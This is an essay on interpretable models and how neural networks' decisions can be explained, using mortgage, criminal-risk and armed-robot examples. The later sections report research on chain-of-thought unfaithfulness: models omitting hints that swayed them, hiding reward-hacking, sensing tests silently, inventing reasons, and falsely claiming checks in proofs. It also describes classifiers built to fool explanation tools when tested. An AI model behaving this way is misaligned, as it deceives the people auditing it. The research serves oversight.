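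This argument is convincing about stand-in models, which are what Rudin means by explanations, but it does not apply to every true statement about a black box. "We would have lent to you if your income had been £10,000 higher" can be exactly true of an enormous neural network, and the bank can check it by running the network again with the higher income. Rudin thinks such statements are generally not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse the result may differ from person to person. An exact explanation can also be simpler than the model, as the rule for the three-weight network is. But that example supports Rudin's case, because a bank that has the rule no longer needs the network.

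Rudin illustrates the danger of unfaithful explanations with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of the scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and may reflect it only through age and criminal history, in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model allowed. This distinction may not comfort a black defendant or an applicant from Harbour, but it matters to anyone who has to repair the system, because removing race from a model that never contained it achieves nothing.

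As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin presents a list of rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, the list is as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those entries, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error on their form (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

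The comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, though. As Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it. The comparison does show that courts were paying for a secret formula that predicted no better than three public rules. Like the mortgage tree, those rules show how they produce a prediction but not whether their criteria are justified. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see exactly why the list predicts his arrest and still ask why his sex should count against him.

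Rudin's evidence from lending is more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants in a competition to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an interpretable model that adds up separate contributions from different factors. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and her team's entry won a prize.

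Rudin suggests why accurate and readable models might exist in many fields. A dataset often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, which she calls a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a theory that still needs support, but the ten mortgage applicants show how it could work. The tree that uses district matches eight of the officers' decisions, and one that uses only income matches seven. Ten records are too few to tell which would do better on the next hundred applicants. The bank therefore can't claim that the data forced it to use district, and someone at the bank has to defend the choice.

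Finding the simple model can be difficult. ID3 and its successors choose one question at a time, and Rudin says that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be enough. She would prefer to search all possible trees for the one that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of endings

Here λ is how much accuracy the user would give up to have one fewer ending. If λ is 0.01, the mortgage tree's total is 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24, because it gets two of the ten cases wrong and has four endings. Without the useless questions about income, it makes the same errors with two endings, and the total falls to 0.22. The search would select the shorter tree, and the woman from Harbour would no longer see her income listed among the steps leading to her refusal. The number of possible models grows extremely fast with the number of questions, but CORELS can rule out most of them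 without examining them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

Rudin tentatively proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, a figure that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use in a dispute.

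One objection to publishing a model is that people will game it. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without spending more, which makes them no more able to repay. A debt ratio may predict repayment quite well until borrowers learn that it affects their score, and a lender has few measures that are both cheap to collect and hard to influence. Rudin's reply that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed is therefore too hasty. Bostrom and Yudkowsky list robustness against manipulation alongside transparency, and a lender may have to give up some of one to get the other.

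### Accuracy on tables, images and language

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her claim applies to data in tables with meaningful columns, where she says complex models often have no significant advantage once someone has prepared the data well. She adds that readable models can help people improve the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came when her team interpreted the results, found mistakes in the records and tried again.

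Later research on data in tables broadly supports her. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. The additive models are like Rudin's FICO entry. Each input has its own curve, which a person can look at, and the model adds up the values from the curves.

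This is much stronger evidence for interpretable models in general than for single decision trees. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux reported in 2022 that tree-based models still outperformed neural networks on typical tables, but those models were forests and boosted trees. In January 2025 Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, did better than boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. No person could simulate any of these models. How much accuracy a bank would lose by using a small tree depends on its own records. Even a small loss can affect many people, since one extra error per hundred applications means 10,000 more wrong decisions in a million.

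When the input is an image, a decision tree could test whether pixel 40,312 is brighter than a certain value, but nobody could say what the answer had to do with a rifle, and if the camera moved slightly, the rifle would fall on other pixels. Even the first test in such a tree fails Lipton's second idea of transparency, decomposability, which requires each input and calculation to have an intuitive meaning.

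The meaning of words depends on their order and context. "The bank owes the applicant" and "the applicant owes the bank" contain the same words, and a decision tree would need different branches for every arrangement that changed the meaning. Neural networks, which include every leading language model in 2026, learn useful intermediate patterns, such as shapes and phrases, without an engineer having to define them.

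For images, Rudin proposes making part of the network readable. She describes a design by Chen, Li and colleagues that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has stored. The network classifies the picture using a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparison is part of the computation. Rudin says these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

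But the layers that measure similarity are as opaque as before. A user who sees two matching heads can't tell whether the match depends on the stripe above the eye or the colour of the leaves behind it. If the armed robot used this design, investigators could see which stored picture of a gunman had matched the unarmed man. They would learn much more than from Arkin's governor, which records only a class and a certainty score, but they would still have to guess what the two pictures had in common.

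### Santos-Lang and the freedom to change norms

Chris Santos-Lang, who has designed computer systems for government and industry, doubts that machines should stick to established rules. His 2014 article *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* describes machines that apply predefined rules as consistent and predictable but unable to learn. It contrasts them with machines that adopt whichever strategy has worked best so far, and with others that produce unpredictable alternatives. Santos-Lang also studies religious texts and draws several lessons from them for anyone who builds moral machines, including "Inherited norms are likely imperfect." He concludes that software should resemble a team whose members evaluate things differently and can go on disagreeing.

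He had first written about the ethics of machines in 2002. In *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011), a note about republishing that paper, he says that readers' comments had changed his mind on one point, and that he now thought pessimism about the future morality of learning machines was no more justified than pessimism about our own children. But parents have many years to correct a child, while a learning machine may be deciding thousands of mortgage applications before its faults are corrected.

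Santos-Lang's 2014 article doesn't discuss decision trees, though people often cite him as a defender of neural networks against them. Its argument works better against a fixed rulebook than against ID3, since a bank can train a new tree at any time. The argument does raise a problem with the data, because the officers' past approvals are inherited norms. A tree trained to copy those approvals will preserve whatever was wrong with them, and so will a neural network trained on the same approvals. To escape the old norms, the bank would have to train either system on something else, such as which borrowers repaid their loans.

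Santos-Lang's own example suggests that rules can change and remain readable. He describes a financial trading machine with a set of rules. One component alters the rules at random, another tests the old and new versions in simulated trading, and the machine discards the version that earns less. The rules may keep changing, but the machine's owner could print them out at any moment. The goal of profit stays the same, even though another of Santos-Lang's lessons is that pursuing measurable reward tends to backfire. A person would have to intervene to replace that goal.

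Courts can follow precedent and still change the law, because a judge who overrules an old decision can identify it and give reasons for rejecting it. Similarly, loan officers who find "grew up in Harbour" at the top of a decision tree can point to that rule and explain why it should be removed. If the same preference is spread across the weights of a neural network, the bank can retrain the network, but it may not know whether the preference is gone until it sees the next year's approval figures.

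## Whether a neural network's reasons can be recovered

The bank can check now whether "Harbour" affects the network's decisions. It can take last month's applications, change "Harbour" to "Hill" on every form, run the network again and count how many refusals turn into approvals. This doesn't require understanding any of the network's weights.

Rerunning old applications counts against Arkin's remark to Weng that neural networks cannot explain a decision afterwards. It does not challenge the third premise of his argument, because it can show that district matters without reconstructing the network's reasoning. Researchers have refined such tests and begun to trace the calculation inside the network. If the network is a language model, which is trained to continue text, they can also ask it for its reasons.

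### Changing the inputs

Feature attribution methods assign each input a score for how much it raised or lowered an output. One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the network and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most.

The mortgage network with three weights is small enough to check this by hand. Its score is 2 × max(0, 0.5 × income − debt), in tens of thousands of pounds, and the bank lends at a score of 1 or more. For the woman with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £22,000, who scored 0.6, LIME with close copies would find

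score = 1 × income − 2 × debt

This is exactly right for her and for anyone in a similar position. For a man who earns £40,000 and owes £30,000, the same method would give both inputs a weight of zero, because small changes to his figures leave his score at 0. Those weights are also correct, but a bank would mislead him if it told him that his debt had played no part in the refusal. If the bank drew the copies from a wider range, his debt would get a negative weight, so the explanation depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with him.

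SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. It compares a case with a reference case and swaps the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. An input's share is the average change in the output when that input is swapped.

Suppose the bank compares the woman with a successful applicant who earns £40,000, owes £10,000 and scores 2. Swapping in her income first raises the score to 3, and her debt then lowers it to 0.6. In the other order, her debt lowers the score to 0 and her income then raises it to 0.6. On average her income adds 0.8 and her debt takes away 2.2, which accounts for the 1.4 points between the two applicants. But the bank could equally have picked a successful applicant who earns £80,000 and owes £30,000, and who also scores 2:

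| Reference applicant | Share of her income | Share of her debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns £40,000, owes £10,000 | +0.8 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| Earns £80,000, owes £30,000 | −2.5 | +1.1 | −1.4 |

So the bank could tell her that her application failed because of her debt, or because of her income, and support either statement with a correct calculation. Each calculation explains why she did worse than a particular person. In practice, SHAP programs usually average the comparisons over a sample of past applicants, but someone still has to choose the sample, and the applicant is unlikely to hear about it.

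A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem by naming a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations give people such explanations of automated decisions. The woman would have got her mortgage with an income of £54,000 or a debt of £20,000, and she can act on either.

Images are harder because the smallest change that turns "combatant" into "non-combatant" is often a faint pattern across thousands of pixels that no person can see. An investigator would learn more from a change that means something to people, such as painting out the object in the dead man's hand and running the frame again. LIME similarly hides patches of a picture. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and LIME highlighted the snow as the evidence for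 "wolf".

A dishonest bank could also fool these methods. Many of the altered copies look unlike any real application, so the bank could write a program that detects them and makes fair decisions only when it is being tested. Slack and colleagues built classifiers in 2020 that used race to decide on real records, while LIME and SHAP attributed those decisions to harmless features. A regulator should therefore choose the test cases herself and make them realistic.

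Even an accurate test doesn't reveal the steps between input and output. Any of these methods will give the same explanation for two networks that produce the same output for every input, however differently the networks calculate it. That may not matter to the mortgage applicant, but it matters for Arkin's premise, which is about the reasoning.

### Tracing one calculation

The steps are hard to find by looking at a language model's units one by one, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic dealt with this by building a more readable substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company had released in October 2024.

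The substitute contains 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many respond to something recognisable, such as a word, a place or a kind of sum, and researchers label them by reading the passages that activate them. For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. It drops the weak links and draws the rest as an attribution graph. Wherever the substitute does not match the original network, the graph contains an "error node", which nobody can interpret.

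When the prompt is 36 + 59, the model answers 95, and the graph shows two calculations running in parallel. In the approximate one, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, which deals only with the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 promotes an answer ending in 5. Either calculation alone would leave several possible answers, but 95 is the only one that fits both.

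Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got its answer. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. They also traced how the model had calculated 95 in this exchange and found the same features as before. They think the explanation differs from the calculation because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote in its training text, while its way of adding is whatever back-propagation happened to produce.

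The reply is unfaithful, but it justifies the answer well. Anyone who doubts that 36 + 59 is 95 can follow the schoolbook method and see that the answer is right. A true account of the two paths would be a weaker justification, because it isn't obvious that an estimate and a last digit will always combine correctly. At least for sums, this is a problem for Arkin's second premise, which accepts only a reconstruction of the actual reasoning as a justification.

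A graph of a substitute model might be unfaithful to the original, for the reason Rudin gives about all stand-in models. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that sets out the method, acknowledges that it uses a substitute. The researchers therefore test the graph's predictions on the original network. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin", and the graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento". There would have been no reason to expect this change if the model had simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

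One of their medical examples is closer to a decision that matters. The prompt describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs on her right side, and asks which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model's answer is visual disturbances. In its graph, the path from the symptoms to this answer runs through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never names. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts, the other diagnosis active in the graph. The suppressed features therefore lay between the symptoms and the advice and affected the advice. This is roughly what an investigator would hope to find when looking for a machine's operative reason, whether or not a machine can have one.

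Other graphs are less clear. For a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggests asking about chest pain, a sensible question because chest pain helps distinguish a blocked artery from heart failure. But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or was influenced partly by the fact that a blocked artery can kill quickly. A doctor could ask the right question for either reason without harming the patient, but after a wrongful killing, a court might care a great deal which of two considerations led to the shooting.

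Labels are another source of error. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active on tables of astronomical observations and on academic references. In one reference it helped predict the year 1995 from a journal's volume number, and when the researchers swapped it for a feature that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998. The label "addition" was correct, but nobody would guess from it that the feature affects bibliographies. Similarly, an investigator who labels a feature "rifle" after looking at a hundred photographs may not know what else activates it.

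The published cases are also the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. They sometimes had to push features far beyond their normal range to change an answer, which suggests that the graph had missed other routes to the original answer. Anthropic (2025) has since released tools that let anyone draw such graphs for popular models with public weights, and says the graphs "(partially)" reveal the model's steps.

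### The words a model is ready to use

A more recent technique reads a model's intermediate state as a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it relies on.

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W turns the list into a score for each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, and the scores determine what comes next. To read h at an earlier layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to it would alter the final numbers, both at that position and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for that layer. Then

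lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The words with the largest shares are those that the state h tends to make the model produce sooner or later, across many contexts. Without the averaging, the list would mostly reflect how the model happened to use h in one particular text.

In one demonstration, researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but the lens also picked up "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model that other researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens found "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, it found "fake" and "fictional" while the model's text gave no sign that it had recognised a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously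 where it had behaved well before. An army testing a robot's software would want to know whether its good behaviour depended on such representations.

Only a few of these word-like representations are strongly active at once, and most of the network's activity lies outside them. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the small part of human thought that a person can put into words, without claiming that the model has experiences. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. In a plain-language summary, Anthropic gives the example of "France". Once that representation is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

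This shows more precisely where Arkin was right. Part of a language model's processing, including much of the complicated processing, takes a form that people can read and the model can report, but the rest does not. If a decision about an applicant depended on an automatic association between her writing style and the word "risk", the lens might show "risk" and nothing about the style.

A list of words also reveals much less than a chain of reasons would. "Debt" and "refuse" might appear together whether the debt counted against the applicant or was too small to affect the decision. The current lens finds only concepts that correspond to single vocabulary items, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it captures the structure only approximately. To learn what "debt" did, a researcher still has to alter the representation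 and see how the decision changes.

### Planted hints

Reading what a language model writes is far easier than reading its internals, which takes access and skill. Many current models write out their working before the answer. This text, called a chain of thought, often looks like exactly the record Arkin wanted.

Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by adding something to the prompt that may sway the answer, then checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question, but answers C when the tester adds that a professor favours C. The hint evidently changed the answer. If the chain of thought discusses only the chemistry, it has left out something that decided the answer. Turpin and colleagues used a design of this kind in 2023 and found that models often gave plausible reasoning that omitted the added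 influence.

Those models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two later models that had been, using six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer than the faithful ones. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the chains of thought slightly more faithful at first, then stopped helping. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

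Young repeated the design with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5 per cent, and acknowledged hints about what the user thought 53.9 per cent of the time.

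These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest, because a person or program has to judge whether a passing reference to the professor counts as admitting his influence. Young reports that three ways of judging the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints about the user's opinion, two of them agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The wide differences between models are probably real, but a figure such as 39.7 per cent depends partly on the method of judging and is not a fixed property of the model.

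Whether a person can recover a model's reasons also depends on which text they can read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the chain of thought with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model. The model mentioned the hint only in its chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in its answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. A bank that showed applicants only the final answer would therefore withhold the cause in most such cases, even when the model had written it down. An auditor who could read the chain of thought would catch many of them, though not all.

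### Contradictions nobody planted

Planted hints are artificial, so tests that use them may not show whether a bank's model leaves anything out when it works from ordinary files. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. They asked models each question in two forms, "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and checked whether the models tended to answer both with yes or both with no.

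When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, it correctly answered no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it tended to answer no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, and a reader would have to compare them to see that the standard changed to suit the answer.

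The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 leading models and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two versions and the errors fitted a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. By this test, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49 per cent of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short allowance for reasoning, on 0.04 per cent. Claude did slightly worse with a much longer allowance. On some questions it had declined to answer for lack of information, it now wrote more and invented grounds for a yes or a no.

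Imperfect recall is a more innocent explanation, but it cannot be the whole one. Changing the order of the names might change which facts a model recalls, and different facts would legitimately lead to a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that they have not settled the direction of causation. But they found that in a median of 18 per cent of the unfaithful pairs, across the eight models with enough cases to compare, the model recalled the same facts both times and reasoned differently from them. They also found that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could partly predict the leaning before any reasoning had begun.

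Researchers found a different fault in proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given a hard competition problem that asked which powers n allow a certain equation to have whole-number solutions. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then stated that after "careful examination of the constraints" no larger n would work. The final answer was right, but the model had made no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. When the researchers reran problems with confirmed faults of this kind, similar shortcuts appeared 65 per cent of the time, compared with 18.8 per cent in general.

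A lender could adapt the reversed questions by asking its model whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B, then swapping the two names and comparing the reasons. A contradiction would show that at least one set of reasons was unsound. Consistent answers would prove much less, because a model that always marks down people from Harbour would pass every time. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that a chain of thought is better for discounting a doubtful answer than for certifying a good one. A rate of 0.04 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the other 99.96 per cent of the reasoning was faithful.

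### When the working does the work

A chain of thought is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers without writing something down, so what they write is part of how they get the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model needs to write it out. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, which the researchers call "performative".

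*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links a model's reliance on its chain of thought to the difficulty of the task. It tests this reliance by inserting an error into the chain of thought and checking whether what follows also goes wrong. If the answer stays the same, the model was evidently not relying on that part of the text.

Another sign is how early the answer is fixed. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written a word did as well as a second language model that read the whole chain of thought. In those cases, much of the outcome was settled before the model's apparent deliberation began.

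This is a problem for banks, because a routine mortgage application, with a few figures and a debt ratio, is easy for a current model. In easy cases, the chain of thought is most likely to play no part in the decision. For long, complicated applications, the chain of thought would be a better record of the model's reasons, but most rejected customers will not have submitted that kind of application.

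### Training a model to describe itself

The hint experiments test what models happen to mention. A model might describe its own decisions much better if asked directly. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

Researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. One, Macbeth, is shopping for a flat. Each option has five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and a random weight between −100 and +100 sets how much the character cares about each attribute. The character picks the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in total, but never showed them the weights, so a model could learn that Macbeth likes low ceilings only from the flats he picked.

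They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were applying. In separate conversations, so that the models couldn't look back at their own choices, they asked how heavily each attribute counted. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For versions of the models that had never seen the characters' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, which rules out good guessing as the explanation.

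The models reported more accurately after the researchers trained them to give the correct weights for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For new characters, about whom the models had only their ordinary assumptions, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. People confabulate too, and the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

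These results are the best evidence that a network can help explain its own decisions accurately, but they fall well short of what the rejected applicant needs. A correlation of 0.74 means that the reported weights account for about 55 per cent of the variation in the real ones (0.74² ≈ 0.55), so a report about any single attribute may be badly wrong. The reports also describe a general policy, and a report could be right that the model usually gives income a lot of weight but wrong about why it turned down this woman. The researchers could check the reports only because they had arranged for the model to decide by a weighted sum.

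Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have given the models two independent tendencies, one to act on certain weights and one to state them. This would make little difference to a regulator while the stated weights match the ones the models act on, but if the bank later retrained its model to decide differently, the model might still report its old weights.

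### Planted thoughts

A researcher can test whether a model's reports depend on its internal state by changing that state and checking whether the reports change to match. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with single concepts. He recorded a model's activity when a prompt asked about a word such as "bread", subtracted its average activity for other words, and kept the difference as a pattern for that concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

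Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable injection strength and layer. In 100 trials with nothing injected, none of the production models claimed to detect anything. The model reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

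In another experiment, Lindsey put a random word into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model answered, correctly, that the word was an accident. But if he also injected the matching pattern at an earlier point in the conversation, the model tended to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for saying it. So the model uses some record of what it was about to say. But the reason it gives may still be made up, and an investigator who heard only the confident explanation would have no way of knowing.

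Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment on large models with public weights. They found that the models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify it, and that their guesses tended to be common, concrete things. A loan officer in a similar position would know that something other than the file had affected her judgement, but would blame the first thing that came to mind.

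Models' ability to notice a foreign concept that a researcher has forced into their processing may improve. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, presented in 2026, traced this ability to the later stages of training and found that it was not just a general tendency to say yes. Removing the internal patterns associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50 per cent, and a pattern trained for the purpose improved it by about 75 per cent. Models can apparently report more than they do by default. However, the concepts in these tests are forced in at high strength, and a bias that developed during training would not stand out in this way.

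Outside checks on what a model writes are also improving. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a method related to the Jacobian lens to every step of a chain of thought and trains a classifier to detect where the text and the internal state diverge. On four datasets, the classifier's balanced accuracy, which weights faithful and unfaithful cases equally, was 28.4 per cent better than that of a language model judging the text alone and, on average, 16.0 per cent better than that of ordinary probes. A detector like this could warn an auditor that a stated reason is false, but she would still have to find the true one.

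### What remains of the third premise

Arkin said that neural networks provide no explanation after a decision. This was already doubtful when he said it, because LIME was a year old, and it is now plainly false. A bank or an army can often establish which inputs were decisive, even if the network itself produces no explanation.

His premise goes further and requires the reasoning itself. If he means that no neural network's reasoning can be reconstructed, the Texas and pre-eclampsia cases are strong evidence against him. Researchers identified an intermediate step, predicted what would happen if they altered it, and were right. Their reconstructions were incomplete, but a court's knowledge of a defendant's thinking is usually incomplete too. These results make Wood and Rebera's claim that large networks are opaque in principle harder to defend.

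The remaining claim is about reliability. The researchers who drew attribution graphs could publish the quarter of cases in which they learned something, whereas someone investigating a death has a single case that she did not choose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) provides a more demanding test than a collection of successes. It uses counterfactual experiments to judge explanations of a model's behaviour, changing the supposed cause and checking what the model does. Interpretability tools, which give access to the model's internals, did not improve on explanations based on the transcript alone, whether or not the model, Qwen3-8B, wrote out its reasoning first. Qwen3-8B is small and the tools are young, but this was a fair test of whether they help explain behaviour that nobody selected in advance.

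Most of this evidence also comes from language models, where researchers can look for words. A network that classifies video frames in an armed robot writes no chain of thought and has no vocabulary for the Jacobian lens to read. An investigator would depend mainly on testing the network with altered frames and on features that she had to label herself.

Arkin can therefore keep a weaker premise, that nobody can yet reliably reconstruct the reasoning behind a particular decision of a large neural network. If a justification requires such a reconstruction every time, this premise is enough to rule out using these networks for decisions to kill. But the ban would then depend on how well current tools can reconstruct that reasoning, and whoever imposed it would have to decide how often the tools must succeed before the ban ends.

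## Machines built to make moral judgments

Even a perfect reconstruction of what happened inside a network would explain only what caused its decision, and someone would still have to argue that the decision was right. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral standards into programs, have looked for ways to have the machine make that argument. Some of their programs can cite a rule and the cases behind it, while others give a verdict without reasons or rely on a second program to supply them.

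### A principle learned from six driving cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson developed GenEth, a program that derives moral principles from cases on which ethicists agree. In one example from *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they ask when a car should take control from its driver.

They start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which is binding unless another duty overrides it. The car has five such duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Each possible action has a whole-number score on each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. GenEth works with the score of the better action minus the score of the worse one:

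| Situation | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave her in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver weaves in and out of her lane on a clear road | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave her in control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
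| Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| Driver has not begun to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. Each row is a positive example, and reversing its signs gives a negative one. The program begins with a principle on which all actions are equally good, and narrows it until it fits every positive example and no negative one. From these six cases it derives that action A is preferable to action B if A's score minus B's score meets any of these conditions:

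- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- harm ≥ 1
- speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

Suppose the car leaves a speeding driver alone because she has set her navigation for a hospital, and a police officer asks why. An engineer can show the officer that leaving her alone scored 2 points higher on preventing harm, that this difference meets the harm condition, and that the condition comes partly from a case about a drive to hospital on which ethicists agreed. The officer can dispute the comparison, the rule or the precedent in this justification.

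The principle also has a fault that simple arithmetic reveals. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves into an empty lane. Taking control to keep the driver in her original lane might score 2 points higher on lane-keeping than leaving her alone, but 4 points lower on preventing harm. The lane condition leaves out harm, so taking control satisfies it, while leaving her alone satisfies the harm condition. When the principle ranks each action above the other, they count as equally good and the car may do either. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover every situation and expect more cases to refine the principle. If the ethicists added the swerve as a seventh case, the program would have to tighten the lane condition.

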